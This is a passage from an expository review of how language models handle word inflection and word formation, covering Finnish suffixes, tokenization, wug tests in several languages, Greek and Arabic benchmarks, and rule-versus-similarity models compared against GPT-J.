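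Resemblance cannot explain this confusion, since *-nne* and *-si* have no letter in common. Grammatical ambiguity cannot explain it either, because it makes the number of *taloni* uncertain but not its owner. Omorfi's faulty stems also matter little here. The rarity of the noun or its case should make no difference, since, as Moisio and colleagues point out, a learner who has a rule for *-nne* can label every form with that ending without learning anything about individual words.

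The errors did not come from random sampling either, since the temperature was zero. For a given number of examples, the prompts differed only in the test word and its dictionary form. If GPT-4-turbo labelled one word in *-nne* as plural and another as singular, something else in the word or its dictionary form must have changed the answer, which a strict rule would not allow.

At least three defenses of GPT-4-turbo attribute its error to how it named the suffix. First, the answer format uses the Finnish words for "singular" and "plural" for both the noun and the owner. The correct answer for *talollenne* ("to your house") is "singular, allative, second person plural", and a model could easily repeat "singular" at the end. Second, Finnish speakers also use the plural form to address one person politely, so a word in *-nne* can refer to a single owner, although grammars call the form plural.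 Third, English uses *your* for both singular and plural owners, which could blur the distinction in a model trained mostly on English.

Any of these could contribute. If repetition of the noun's number does, the error should be more common with singular nouns than with plural ones. Moisio and colleagues published separate matrices for number and owner, so their results don't show whether it was. But these defences only explain why the label might be difficult. They don't explain why GPT-4-turbo labelled nearly all words correctly but not a few, since a rule for naming the suffix would have covered those too.

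GPT-4-turbo seems to have learned something general about *-nne*, since its near-perfect score on forms it had probably never seen rules out simple memorisation. Its few errors suggest that the ending was a very strong cue which other features of the word could occasionally outweigh.

### Do the word pieces cause the errors?

One such feature could be how the model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, divided the word. Moisio and colleagues looked at the first two test words for which Poro got the possessor wrong. Both end in *-mme*, which means "our", and neither GPT nor Llama2 mislabelled them. The table shows how each model's tokenizer split the two words, and its average token length across all the test words.

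| Tokenizer | *lyhtyjämme*, "our lanterns" | *tarttumassamme*, "in our infection" | Letters per token | Letters in last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poro | ly + hty + jämme | t + art + t + um + assamme | 3.55 | 4.42 |
| Llama2 | ly + ht + yj + äm + me | tart + t + um + ass + am + me | 2.16 | 2.41 |
| GPT | ly + ht + y + j + äm + me | t + art + t + um + ass + am + me | 2.26 | 2.78 |

A Finnish possessive suffix has two or three letters, but Poro's last token averages more than four, so it usually includes part of the case ending, as in *jämme* and *assamme*. GPT and Llama2 don't follow the grammar any better. A linguist would divide the end of *tarttumassamme* into *ssa* ("in") and *mme*, but these models' tokens *ass*, *am* and *me* split both suffixes. They still pass the two-letter check, which only requires *me* to be a separate token.

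This is a plausible explanation of why Poro lagged behind on the suffix, but the evidence is thin. Moisio and colleagues chose the two words because they were errors, and they did not report whether Poro did better on words where its tokenizer left the suffix separate.

Splitting explains less about the other results. The two GPT models split words in the same way, yet GPT-4-turbo did far better than GPT-3.5-turbo. The small networks processed words letter by letter and still got the full label wrong for at least 16% of them. It is also unclear how splitting affects similar forms. *Huonetta* and *huoneetta* differ by one letter, but a tokenizer may turn them into quite different sequences. Moisio and colleagues did not publish the splits of the abessives that GPT-4-turbo mislabelled.

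*Morphemes Without Borders* (Alakeel, Qwaider and colleagues, 2026) offers a wider comparison between tokenizers, testing seven models on how Arabic builds words from a root and a pattern. The root is usually three consonants, such as *k-t-b* for writing, and the pattern puts vowels and other letters around them, as in *maktub*. The study first compared each tokenizer's splits with a linguistic division of the words into morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts. It then gave each model a root and a pattern and asked for the word, using 130 combinations with real roots and 100 with invented ones. The table gives the results for standard Arabic, with one solved example in the prompt.

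| Model | Tokens per word | Morpheme boundaries where it splits | Splits that fall on a boundary | Correct, real roots | Correct, invented roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.76 | 17% | 18% | 97% | 97% |
| GPT-4 | 4.01 | 85% | 23% | 95% | 92% |
| Fanar | 1.91 | 21% | 18% | 57% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 | 2.11 | 33% | 24% | 43% | 30% |
| Cohere | 1.92 | 22% | 19% | 44% | 29% |
| ALLaM | 1.24 | 6% | 18% | 67% | 20% |
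| Llama 3 | 2.15 | 27% | 19% | 26% | 10% |

GPT-4's tokenizer finds most of the morpheme boundaries only because it cuts words into about four pieces, and more than three quarters of its cuts fall in the wrong place. GPT-4o's tokenizer produces less than half as many pieces per word and misses most of the boundaries. Both models handled invented roots almost as well as real ones, so neither way of splitting words prevented them from applying a pattern to new roots. ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, keeps 84% of the morphemes whole inside its tokens, yet its accuracy fell from 67% on real roots to 20% on invented ones. Fanar is the only one of the seven models whose developers designed the tokenizer around morphemes. It held up better on invented roots than the other small models but still got nearly half wrong. Alakeel and colleagues conclude that splitting words at morpheme boundaries is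 neither necessary nor sufficient for producing correct forms.

The evidence better supports the "not necessary" half of that conclusion, because one model that succeeds with poor splits is enough to establish it, and there are two. Whether good splits would help is harder to tell. The five models other than GPT-4 and GPT-4o are small, with seven to nine billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. They also differ in their training data and in how well they follow instructions. These differences could hide any advantage from better splitting, and Alakeel and colleagues say that their correlations do not establish causes. Arabic patterns also differ from Finnish endings because the letters of root and pattern alternate, so no way of cutting a word leaves each in one piece, whereas Finnish *talossani* divides into *talo*, *ssa* and *ni*.

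Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor (2025) cover more languages with endings of this kind in *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages*. They measured how well the splits of five tokenizers matched the division of words into stem and affixes, and compared the results with models' scores on seven tasks. For the English word *books*, the ideal split is *book* + *s*. A tokenizer that cuts it into *boo*, *k* and *s* finds the true boundary but adds a false one. They counted both missed and false boundaries, because otherwise a tokenizer that cut every word into single letters would get a perfect score.

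Arnett and colleagues found that the match between splits and morphemes explained about 2% of the variation in the models' scores when they measured it by the morpheme boundaries found, and 0.5% when they measured it by the share of splits that were correct. Models with better-matched splits did marginally worse. The researchers do not regard this as conclusive, because they cite more than a dozen earlier studies that linked splits following morphemes to better results, and several others that found no benefit.

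Their measure also misses the boundary that matters most for Poro, the one between suffixes. It extends MorphScore, which *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (2024) introduced for 22 languages. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) objects that the original score checked only the boundary between stem and suffix and ignored boundaries between suffixes, which may matter more. The 2025 extension allows for a prefix as well, but still treats everything after the stem as a single suffix. *MoirfEolas and CríochScore* (2026), a study of Irish, repeats the objection for languages that string many suffixes together, such as Turkish. Finnish is another. For *talossani*, the score would check for a split after *talo* but not between *ssa* and *ni*, and Moisio and colleagues suspect that the fusion of those two endings is involved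 in Poro's errors.

The tasks are a further limitation, because most test general abilities such as reasoning or sorting texts by topic. Only one tests grammar, by checking whether a model prefers a verb that agrees with its subject. A tokenizer could make a suffix harder to recognise without much effect on scores on these tasks, because a sentence usually contains other clues about who owns what.

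In *MORFES*, a test of Greek inflection, Perros, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2026) suggest that the amount and quality of later training in Greek may matter more than the tokenizer. They infer this from the results of Arnett and colleagues and did not vary the tokenizer themselves. Alakeel and colleagues ask for controlled experiments on tokenizer design. For Finnish, that would mean training the same network twice on the same text, changing only how words are split, and comparing the two versions' errors on words like *lyhtyjämme*.

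## Producing rare and invented forms

A model can correctly identify an inflected form but fail to produce it, as GPT-4o did with the Finnish verb form *todennee*. Production tests require the model to generate the form itself, but a model can pass them on common words by repeating forms from its training data.

Researchers keep memorized answers out of such tests by inventing words, as Berko did with *wug*, or by using real words that are rare. They can also ask for a rare combination of grammatical categories, as in the Finnish for "without our lanterns".

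With rare real words, testers can look up the right answer in a grammar or dictionary, but they cannot be sure that the form was absent from the model's training data. With invented words, speakers may disagree about the right answer. The model also has to treat a nonexistent word as real and copy it letter by letter before adding an ending.

Copying the stem can itself cause failures. In *Can a Transformer Pass the Wug Test?*, Liu and Hulden (2021) trained small transformers only to inflect words, giving them a dictionary form and a list of categories and having them spell out the inflected form. When the Finnish training data contained all the forms of 100 words, about 7,100 examples, the network almost completely failed on other words. The same kind of network did far better after 1,000 examples from 985 different words, although only 3% of the test words were among those 985. Liu and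 Hulden then added 2,000 examples in which the network only had to repeat uninflected words, including those in the test. Its accuracy rose dramatically, even though it saw no inflected form of any test word. Without the added examples, the network had evidently learned something about the endings but could not copy an unfamiliar stem, so a wrong answer on an invented word does not always mean that a network lacks the rule.

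### Real-word bias in ChatGPT, 2023

Large language models copy unfamiliar words much more easily, but the first one tested broadly in this way also had trouble with the stems. *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs* (Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues, 2023) tested the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT in four languages. (Weissweiler is also an author of *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*.) For English, the researchers changed one or two letters in 50 irregular verbs to make words such as *veed*, then asked for the past tense with sentences like "They wug all the time. In fact, they ___ just yesterday." The other tasks were German plurals, Tamil past tenses and several Turkish forms.

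Volunteers inflected the same words in English, German and Tamil. They often disagreed, giving *veeded*, *ved* and *vode* for *veed*, so Weissweiler and colleagues accepted any of the five most common human answers. For Turkish, where the sounds of a word fully determine its endings, they accepted only one answer.

| Task | ChatGPT with its best prompt | One volunteer against the others | Best program trained for the task |
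|---|---|---|---|
| English past tense | 83% | 88% | 100% |
| German plural | 89% | 88% | 94% |
| Tamil past tense | 43% | 44% | 63% |
| Turkish accusative | 59% | not measured | 68% |

Weissweiler and colleagues concluded that claims of human-like language skill were premature. The comparison with people supports that conclusion less than the comparison with the programs does. ChatGPT agreed with the volunteers about as often as they agreed with one another in German and Tamil, and slightly less often in English. The Tamil figures come from only five speakers.

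The English result still bears on whether models learn rules, because the most common human answer was always the regular past tense. Adding *-ed* every time, with the usual spelling changes, would have given a perfect score, and a simple program that learns endings by comparing spellings achieved one. ChatGPT, whose training data must have included *-ed* on many thousands of verbs, got about one invented verb in six wrong.

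In many of its errors, ChatGPT got the tense or number right but replaced the invented stem with that of a common real word with a similar spelling. It gave *blushed* as the past tense of *blus*, *fried* for *fride* and *did* for *dedo*. In German it gave *Institute* ("institutes") as the plural of *Instite*. Weissweiler and colleagues call this real-word bias. They suggest that ChatGPT produces a word that fits the meaning of the request instead of attaching an ending to a stem, so a familiar word close to that meaning displaces the invented one. The bias was strongest in English and German, the two languages with the most training text.

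A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT took *blus* for a misspelling of *blush*, as it usually would be in ordinary text. Under either explanation, ChatGPT inflected the wrong word. The error is therefore weak evidence about whether ChatGPT had a rule for the past tense, and it makes the invented-word score a poor measure of such a rule.

German has eight ways to form a plural, none of which applies to most nouns. On the German plurals, ChatGPT gave *-en* 77 times and *-s* 79 times where the volunteers' usual answer was *-e*. German speakers extend *-en* and *-s* to new nouns most readily, much as English speakers extend *-ness* more readily than *-ity*. ChatGPT had picked up this preference from text and exaggerated it.

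### Longer words in Turkish and Finnish

English and German nouns and verbs usually take one ending at a time, but Turkish and Finnish words can take several in a row. In *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Circi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can put such endings in the right order. Each prompt gave a root and a shuffled list of endings, and the model had to build a correct word using all of them. In one Turkish item the root was the invented *ihek*, which the prompt defined as meaning *emek* ("labour"), and the endings were *in*, *imiz*, *ler* and *çi*. The correct answer was *ihekçilerimizin* (*ihek-çi-ler-imiz-in*), "of our labourers".

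The best model, a GPT-4 version from early 2024, correctly built 44% of the Turkish words with invented roots and 34% of the Finnish ones. On a sample of the items, two native speakers of each language averaged 95% in Turkish and 83% in Finnish. With real roots, GPT-4 scored about ten points higher, and the speakers only about two. The table breaks down the results for invented roots by the number of pieces. "Random" is a program that attaches the pieces in random order.

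| Pieces | Turkish: GPT-4 | Turkish: speakers | Turkish: random | Finnish: GPT-4 | Finnish: speakers | Finnish: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| 2 | 72% | 95% | 49% | 66% | 90% | 46% |
| 3 | 56% | 95% | 15% | 24% | 95% | 18% |
| 4 | 37% | 100% | 5% | 5% | 80% | 11% |
| 5 | 24% | 95% | 1% | 13% | 80% | 3% |
| 6 | 12% | 100% | 0% | 9% | 60% | 4% |
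| 7 | 10% | 80% | 0% | – | – | – |

As the random program's scores show, the task measures only whether a model can put endings in the right order, because the prompt supplies each ending with the right vowels. With one ending there is nothing to order, so GPT-4's score of 97% is not impressive. Two endings have two possible orders, three have six, and seven have 5,040.

GPT-4's Turkish scores fall at a fairly even rate, from 97% with one piece to 10% with seven. Each extra piece cuts the score by about 31% on average, since 0.97 × 0.69⁶ is about 0.10. A model that partly knows the order of Turkish endings, and makes a mistake at each step with roughly the same probability, would be expected to produce this pattern. The speakers' scores fall from 100% to 80% over the same range, which is less than 4% per piece. GPT-4 was therefore much less reliable at each step, and the gap widened as the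 words got longer.

The Finnish scores need more caution. The speakers also did worse on long words, and each of their figures comes from ten words. Some of the pieces were not endings. In the item *motivaationnostatussalaisuuksiani*, roughly "my secrets for raising motivation", *motivaatio* and *nostatus* are the front parts of a compound. GPT-4 did worse than the random program on the Finnish words with four pieces, so it was not simply guessing the order there.

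Ismayilzada and colleagues checked 363 of GPT-4's Turkish errors by hand. With real roots, only 31% of the wrong answers were ungrammatical. Most were valid Turkish words that did not follow the instructions, often because GPT-4 had added endings that were not on the list. This is another form of real-word bias, and it means the scores on real roots understate GPT-4's command of Turkish. With invented roots, 79% of the wrong answers were ungrammatical.

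When GPT-4 had to reason step by step, it often attached the pieces in the order they were listed. Given the root *hedef* ("target") and the pieces *in*, *diğ* and *le*, it built *hedefin*, then *hedefindiğ*, then *hedefindiğle*, and supplied a meaning for each. The correct order gives *hedeflediğin*, "that you target". Reasoning did not raise GPT-4's scores, but listing the pieces in the correct order improved results by up to 20% across the models. Even a gain that large would leave GPT-4 well behind the speakers, although the task then required only copying the pieces in order.

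In a second task, the models only had to judge whether a finished word was correct. For each root with one ending, GPT-4 saw a right form and a wrong one. It judged both correctly for 88% of the real Turkish roots but only 31% of the invented ones, which is about chance. The speakers judged all of them correctly. In most of its errors on the invented roots, GPT-4 rejected the correct form. It may have rejected the root rather than the ending, even though the prompt had defined the root.

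### One plural ending in four languages

A simpler test a year later had a very different outcome. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, invented 30 nouns each in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish by changing the first consonant of a real noun. The English ones included *mucumber*, *rospital* and *capkin*. The prompt mentioned one of these things in a garden, then another, and asked for the word for two of them. Forty native speakers of each language answered the same questions.

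The speakers' accuracy ranged from 85% in English to 96% in Spanish. ChatGPT-4, DeepSeek, Grok 3 and Mistral all scored 100% in Spanish, and Mistral also did so in English. Only BERT, a 2018 model that fills in blanks, failed in all four languages. Without BERT, the models and the speakers did not differ significantly overall, but in English the models did significantly better.

Some English speakers wrote *computer* for *fomputer*, made typing errors or entered a stray word such as "yes", so their low score does not mean that they lacked the plural rule. The models made none of these mistakes. The people now showed the real-word bias that had distinguished ChatGPT in 2023. Both groups sometimes gave *sungi* as the plural of *sungus*, a reasonable analogy with *fungi* that Pantelidou and colleagues counted as an error.

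The models did worst in Catalan, but their errors were often in spelling. The plural of the invented *fronja* should be *fronges*, because Catalan writes *g* instead of *j* before *e*. Some models wrote *fronjes*, which has the right plural ending. Pantelidou and colleagues found that a language's number of speakers predicted the models' accuracy better than the complexity of its grammar did. They treat the number of speakers as a stand-in for the amount of training text. The finding rests on only four languages, so it is suggestive at best.

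### Why the scores disagree

The age of the models explains part of the gap between these studies, but word length explains more, since the same GPT-4 family scored 10% on the longest Turkish words and did as well as people on the plurals. All the plural items needed one ending, and in Ismayilzada and colleagues' test GPT-4 also did well when there was one piece to attach. A steady error rate per ending would hardly show in a word with one ending, such as *mucumbers*, but would add up in longer words.

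Performance also depends on the language, though perhaps less on its number of speakers than one might expect. The models had much more trouble with Turkish than with Greek or Catalan, although Turkish has many more speakers. This fits an effect of word length better than an effect of speaker numbers.

Results can depend on the task even for a single ending in one language. GPT-4 scored 97% on Turkish words with one ending because the prompt supplied the ending. In the test by Weissweiler and colleagues, ChatGPT had to choose the ending itself, and its best score was 59%. For example, the accusative of the invented word *börüt* is *börüdü*, which requires picking the vowel *ü* from four options and changing *t* to *d*. When the Turkish task combined several categories, as in the form meaning "I heard that you have not [done something]", the best average fell to 33%. ChatGPT is the older model,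 which explains some of the gap, but a test that supplies the endings doesn't measure whether a model can choose them.

A perfect score on the plural test cannot show whether a model applies a rule or works by analogy. *Mucumber*, for example, differs from *cucumber* by one letter, so a model that copies the plural of the nearest familiar noun will nearly always be right. Long words are harder to build by analogy, because few familiar words end in the same five or six pieces. The tests on which models matched people therefore provide the least evidence of how the models produced their answers.

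### Rare words in Greek

Perros and colleagues chose real words for their Greek test, MORFES, partly because invented words provoke the real-word bias. They published it in July 2026 with 500 items, 300 on verbs and 100 each on nouns and adjectives. Half of the items require one form and half require a set, such as all six persons of a verb in one tense. Many require a change in the stem as well as an ending, as when *paralamváno* ("I receive") becomes *parélava* ("I received"). Each item has a recognition version, in which the model chooses among four similar answers, and a production version, in which it must write the answer with the accent in the right place.

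The test uses mostly uncommon words, but they are not very rare. Perros and colleagues measured frequency in film and television subtitles and treated a word as rare if it occurred at most about once per million words. A little under half of their words met that standard, and most of the others occurred between one and ten times per million. A word that occurs once per million words would appear about a thousand times in a billion words of such text. A model could therefore have stored many of its forms, although the particular form tested is usually rarer than the word as a whole.

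The table gives the results. Its third column estimates *k*, the share of answers a model has learned, from the model's recognition score. The estimate assumes that the model guesses among four options on the rest, which gives an expected score of *k* + (1 − *k*)/4.

| Model | Recognition | Estimated share known | Production, whole item correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophea-Genesis-1 (27B) | 91% | 88% | 84% |
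| Sophea-Titan-1 (27B) | 84% | 79% | 71% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 82% | 76% | 63% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64% | 52% | 53% |
| EuroLLM-22B | 84% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-32B | 77% | 70% | 35% |
| Krikri-8B | 82% | 75% | 30% |
| Meltemi-7B | 77% | 69% | 14% |

Most models recognised many more forms than they could write. Lucky guesses do not explain this gap, and neither does the strict scoring of production, under which one mistake makes a whole set of six forms count as wrong. Krikri got only 31% of forms right even when they were scored individually. Perros and colleagues suggest that Krikri and Meltemi, both built for Greek, rely more on memorised forms than on rules. Meltemi may instead have failed to give its answers in the format the prompt asked for, since it scored only 35% on a general test of following instructions in English, against 81% for Krikri.

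The first two models in the table come from KIEFER, the Athens company that built the test. Its researchers wrote the questions with the help of the language model Claude Opus 4.8, and one linguist checked them all. KIEFER published the test and its leading model, so outsiders can repeat the measurement, but they cannot check how the company trained the model because the training data are secret.

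Sophea-Genesis-1 is a version of Qwen3.6-27B with extra training, which raised its production score from 63% to 84%. Perros and colleagues say that they kept every word in MORFES out of the training material on inflection. If so, the model learned something from other words that it could apply to these, and recall cannot explain the gain. The gain could still come from better analogies or better rules.

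All the models answered without first writing out their reasoning, although several can reason. A model might do better if it first wrote out how Greek verbs form the past tense. The test also left out the largest commercial models, so it does not show how well the best current models inflect Greek.

### Rare and impossible forms in Arabic

*YallaMorph*, which a team centred on New York University Abu Dhabi published in September 2026, is much larger, with 663,804 items. CamelMorph, a rule-based program for Arabic, produced all of them. Each item gives a dictionary form, an English meaning and a list of grammatical categories. For the verb "write" with the categories third person, masculine, singular, imperfective, indicative and active, the answer is *yaktubu*, "he writes". About two thirds of the items also attach small words such as "and" or "it" to the form, as in *wayaktubūnahā*, "and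 they write it".

The team tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and five open models, four of them built for Arabic. Given ten examples, GPT-5.4 got 67% of the forms right and Gemini 61%. None of the Arabic models scored above 37%. These scores exclude the marks for short vowels, which ordinary Arabic text mostly leaves out. When the marks also had to be right, GPT-5.4 scored 52%. The prompt forbade reasoning in the answer, and OpenAI has since released newer models. The team reported no human comparison, and an educated Arabic speaker would also make mistakes on some of the rarer forms and on the vowel marks.

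The next table shows GPT-5.4's accuracy by how often the requested form appears in a large body of Arabic text, with some frequency bands omitted.

| Occurrences of the form | Items | Correct, ignoring vowel marks | Correct with vowel marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 million | 721 | 90% | 80% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 14,068 | 88% | 77% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 36,022 | 84% | 70% |
| 1 to 10 | 55,908 | 82% | 66% |
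| none | 397,179 | 71% | 52% |
| no such form exists | 85,378 | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The last row covers requests for forms that Arabic grammar doesn't allow. For example, the noun *maktab* ("office") is always masculine, and adding the feminine ending gives a different word, *maktaba* ("library"). The prompt included an instruction to answer "IMPOSSIBLE" in such cases. GPT-5.4 did so for one in eight of them and produced something for nearly all the others.

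GPT-5.4 also gave no form for many requests that had an answer. It returned no form for about 31,000 items (4.7%), and only about 10,700 of these, roughly a third, were truly impossible.

Recall does not explain these errors, because nobody writes forms that don't exist. GPT-5.4 seems to have learned how to make a feminine without learning which nouns have one. This could be a rule that covers too wide a category, or a habit of producing any form requested. The items requesting nonexistent forms also lower its overall score. It was right about 75% of the time on forms that do exist, ignoring vowel marks.

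Of 100 errors the team checked on forms without attached words, 41 were answers to impossible requests, 29 were wrong only in the vowel marks, and 19 had a wrong stem or ending. With attached words, the share of errors with a wrong stem or ending rose to 39 in 100. GPT-5.4 seldom got the attached words themselves wrong, but it made more mistakes in the words they were attached to. As in Turkish, adding parts to a word made errors more likely.

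### What a frequency slope shows

A frequency slope is the fall in accuracy from common forms to rare ones. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell only from 90% to 82% as forms became about a million times rarer, and it was still correct on 71% of forms that never occurred in the text. It therefore behaved neither like a model that had only memorised forms nor like one with a perfect rule.

*YallaMorph* attributes the slope to a strong reliance on exposure and memorisation, but memorisation does not easily explain the 71%. Some of the nearly 400,000 forms missing from a very large sample of Arabic must have occurred in GPT-5.4's training data, which are not public, but most probably did not. Memorisation probably helped with the common forms, and GPT-5.4 must have had another way to build the rest.

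That other way could still be a rule, because an imperfectly learned rule can also produce a slope. Moisio and colleagues' small networks labelled new Finnish forms more accurately when trained on more examples. A language model likewise learns common categories from many examples and rare ones from few, so its procedure for the rare ones will be less reliable, even if it applies that procedure to every word in the same way.

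Length can add to the drop in accuracy on rare forms, because they tend to have more parts and each part is another chance of error, as in the Turkish test. Some errors may also come from misinterpreting the request. GPT-5.4 missed a tenth of the forms that occur more than a million times, which it surely learned, so it probably misinterpreted some of the requested categories. This may happen more often with rare categories, because their names are unfamiliar too.

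GPT-5.4's accuracy depended less on how rare a word was than on how rare its combination of grammatical categories was. For forms without attached words, it scored 69% on the most common words and 66% on words that never occurred in a reference collection of Arabic texts, a small difference, as expected if the model applies a rule. It scored 80% on the most frequent quarter of category combinations and 64% on those that never occurred in the collection. With vowel marks, the scores for these two groups of combinations were 65% and 45%.

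GPT-5.4's results on rare words are therefore fairly close to what a strict rule would produce, although it made many errors at every frequency. It learned some categories better than others, which would not happen if it had a strict rule for each. For a rare Finnish case such as the abessive, this pattern would mean lower accuracy on both common and uncommon nouns.

We cannot tell from average scores whether such a drop comes from a weak rule or from a heuristic. As with the Finnish confusions, errors that cluster on look-alikes would suggest a heuristic. *YallaMorph* reports accuracy by root type and by frequency, but not how errors within one rare combination are distributed over individual words. The test items are public, so other researchers could rerun the models and check.

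## Rules or similarity: comparing models of generalisation

To get past the limits of average scores, researchers can write a rule account and a similarity account as computer programs, train both on the same text, and see which makes the same choices as the language model. Only words on which the programs disagree help to decide between the two accounts. *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with English nouns formed from adjectives.

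English forms most nouns from adjectives by adding *-ity* or *-ness*, as in *availability* and *selfishness*. This is word formation rather than inflection because it creates a new word. Hofmann and colleagues chose it because the choice of ending varies. Adjectives in *-able* nearly always take *-ity* and those in *-ish* take *-ness*, so a rule and a comparison with similar words predict the same ending. Adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous* can take either (*sensitivity*, but *attentiveness*), so the two accounts can predict different endings.

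### Merging words into rules

*Modeling English Past Tense Intuitions with Minimal Generalization* (Albright and Hayes, 2002) describes the rule program, the Minimal Generalization Learner. It starts from pairs such as *miss* and *missed* and writes a separate rule for each word, such as "add *t* after *miss*". When two rules make the same change, the program keeps what their contexts share and replaces the rest with a more general description. From *miss* and *press* it gets "add *t* after a vowel of this type followed by *s*". It repeats this over the whole vocabulary and keeps all the rules it finds, from very narrow ones to "add *d* to any verb".

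It then scores each rule. The scope of a rule is the number of known words that fit its context, and its hits are the words for which it gives the right form. Hits divided by scope is the rule's reliability. A rule that is right for 5 words out of 5 deserves less trust than one that is right for 990 out of 1,000, so the program lowers the scores of rules with little evidence:

p = (hits + 0.5) / (scope + 1)

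confidence = p − z × √(p × (1 − p) / scope)

The value of z sets how much the program lowers its confidence in rules that apply to few cases. With z = 1.15, the rule that is correct in 5 out of 5 cases gets a confidence of 0.77, and the rule that is correct in 990 out of 1,000 gets 0.99. For a new word, the program uses the applicable rule with the highest confidence.

Rácz, Beckner and colleagues (2020), in *Morphological convergence as on-line lexical analogy*, use the invented verb *splive* as an example. One rule adds *d* after a group of sounds that includes *v*, and it is right for 698 of 712 verbs. Another rule, which gives *splove*, is right for *drive*, *strive* and *dive* but wrong for *arrive*, *thrive*, *contrive*, *connive* and the rare *rive*, so its reliability is 3/8. The program therefore rates *splived* higher.

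### Adding up similarities

The similarity program, the Generalized Context Model, comes from psychological research on how people sort things into categories. It forms no rules and stores every example. To inflect a new word, it measures the distance *d* from that word to each stored word, which is the cost of the changes that turn one into the other. Adding or removing a sound costs 1, and replacing a sound costs less if the two are alike. The program then converts each distance into a similarity:

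similarity = e^(−d/s)

An identical word has a similarity of 1, and the value falls quickly as the distance grows. The setting *s* controls how quickly. With a small *s*, only the closest words matter, while a larger *s* gives more distant words a say. Rácz and colleagues got the best match to people's answers with *s* = 0.9. The support for an outcome such as *-ity* is its share of the total:

support for *-ity* = (sum of similarities to stored *-ity* words) / (sum of similarities to all stored words)

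The program can count each stored word once, however common it is, or count every occurrence by multiplying each similarity by the word's frequency. Linguists call the first count type frequency and the second token frequency. "Token" here means one occurrence of a word, not the piece of text that a language model reads.

### One invented adjective, two programs

*Recentive* is one of the invented adjectives that Hofmann and colleagues used. Suppose that the programs know only five real adjectives. To keep the sums short, suppose also that the distance is the number of letters that differ, that *s* is 1, and that the nouns have the made-up frequencies in the table.

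| Stored adjective | Its noun | Distance from *recentive* | Similarity | Occurrences of the noun | Similarity × occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| receptive | receptivity | 1 | 0.368 | 400 | 147.2 |
| sensitive | sensitivity | 4 | 0.018 | 1,000 | 18.3 |
| retentive | retentiveness | 1 | 0.368 | 20 | 7.4 |
| attentive | attentiveness | 3 | 0.050 | 300 | 14.9 |
| inventive | inventiveness | 3 | 0.050 | 200 | 10.0 |

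If the similarity program counts each word once, *-ity* scores 0.386 and *-ness* scores 0.467, so *recentiveness* is the preferred form, with 55% of the total. If it counts every occurrence, *-ity* scores 165.5 and *-ness* scores 32.3, so *recentivity* is preferred, with 84%, almost entirely because the noun *receptivity* is so common.

The three *-ness* adjectives all end in *-entive*, so the rule program forms the rule "add *-ness* after *-entive*", which is right for 3 words out of 3 and has a confidence of 0.66. The two *-ity* adjectives share only *-tive*, an ending that all five words have, so the rule "add *-ity* after *-tive*" is right for 2 out of 5 and has a confidence of 0.16. The program therefore picks *recentiveness*. Counting occurrences instead of words would not change its choice, because the *-entive* rule would be right 520 times out of 520 and the *-tive* rule 1,400 times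 out of 1,920. The program would still prefer the narrower rule, which has no exceptions, however common *receptivity* became.

### Which program describes people better

Researchers first used these programs to model how people form past tenses, and their results conflict. Albright and Hayes (2003) found in *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses* that the rule program matched people's judgements of invented verbs better than the similarity program did. The similarity program missed patterns that depend on abstract properties of a word, and it gave implausible answers based on a single very similar verb.

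*Rules, Analogy, and Social Factors codetermine past-tense formation patterns in English* (Rácz, Beckner and colleagues, 2014) reported the opposite result from the 2003 study, using 316 invented verbs and about a hundred Americans. The similarity program's predictions had a correlation of 0.50 with people's choices, compared with 0.39 for the rule program's. Part of the difference came from verbs like *vurt* and *slurt*. The only English verb that provides a pattern for leaving these unchanged in the past tense is *hurt*, and people seemed to follow it more than the rule program predicted. Relying on one similar word, which had counted against the similarity program in 2003, therefore helped it here. The rule program did better on verbs like *drive*, and adding it to the similarity program improved the predictions.

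### The test on GPT-J

Hofmann and colleagues tested GPT-J, a language model from 2021 with six billion parameters. Because its training text, the Pile, is public, they could train both programs on the adjectives and nouns that GPT-J had read, which is impossible with most commercial models.

They generated 50 invented adjectives for each of four endings, such as *tegornable*, *friquish*, *cormasive* and *momogorous*, and checked that neither the adjectives nor their possible *-ity* and *-ness* nouns occur in the Pile. They then compared the probabilities GPT-J gave to the two nouns after 12 prompts. Some prompts asked for a noun, and others gave only the adjective and an arrow. The table shows how many different nouns of each kind the Pile contains, and how often each program made the same choice as GPT-J.

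| Adjective ending | Nouns in *-ity* | Nouns in *-ness* | Rules, each word once | Rules, by occurrences | Similarity, each word once | Similarity, by occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 11,081 | 1,034 | 89% | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| *-ish* | 0 | 1,502 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| *-ive* | 4,508 | 2,438 | 66% | 66% | 62% | 69% |
| *-ous* | 1,372 | 2,450 | 66% | 61% | 61% | 70% |

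All four versions made identical choices on the regular endings, so even good results from GPT-J on these words cannot show whether it uses a rule or similarity. On *-ive* and *-ous*, the similarity program that counts occurrences matched GPT-J most closely.

The adjective *pepulative* shows how the programs differ. In the rule program, *-ity* was the most reliable choice after *-tive*. But *pepulative* closely resembles *manipulative*, and the Pile contains *manipulativeness* 1,544 times and *manipulativity* only 26 times. The similarity program chose *-ness* when it counted occurrences, and so did GPT-J.

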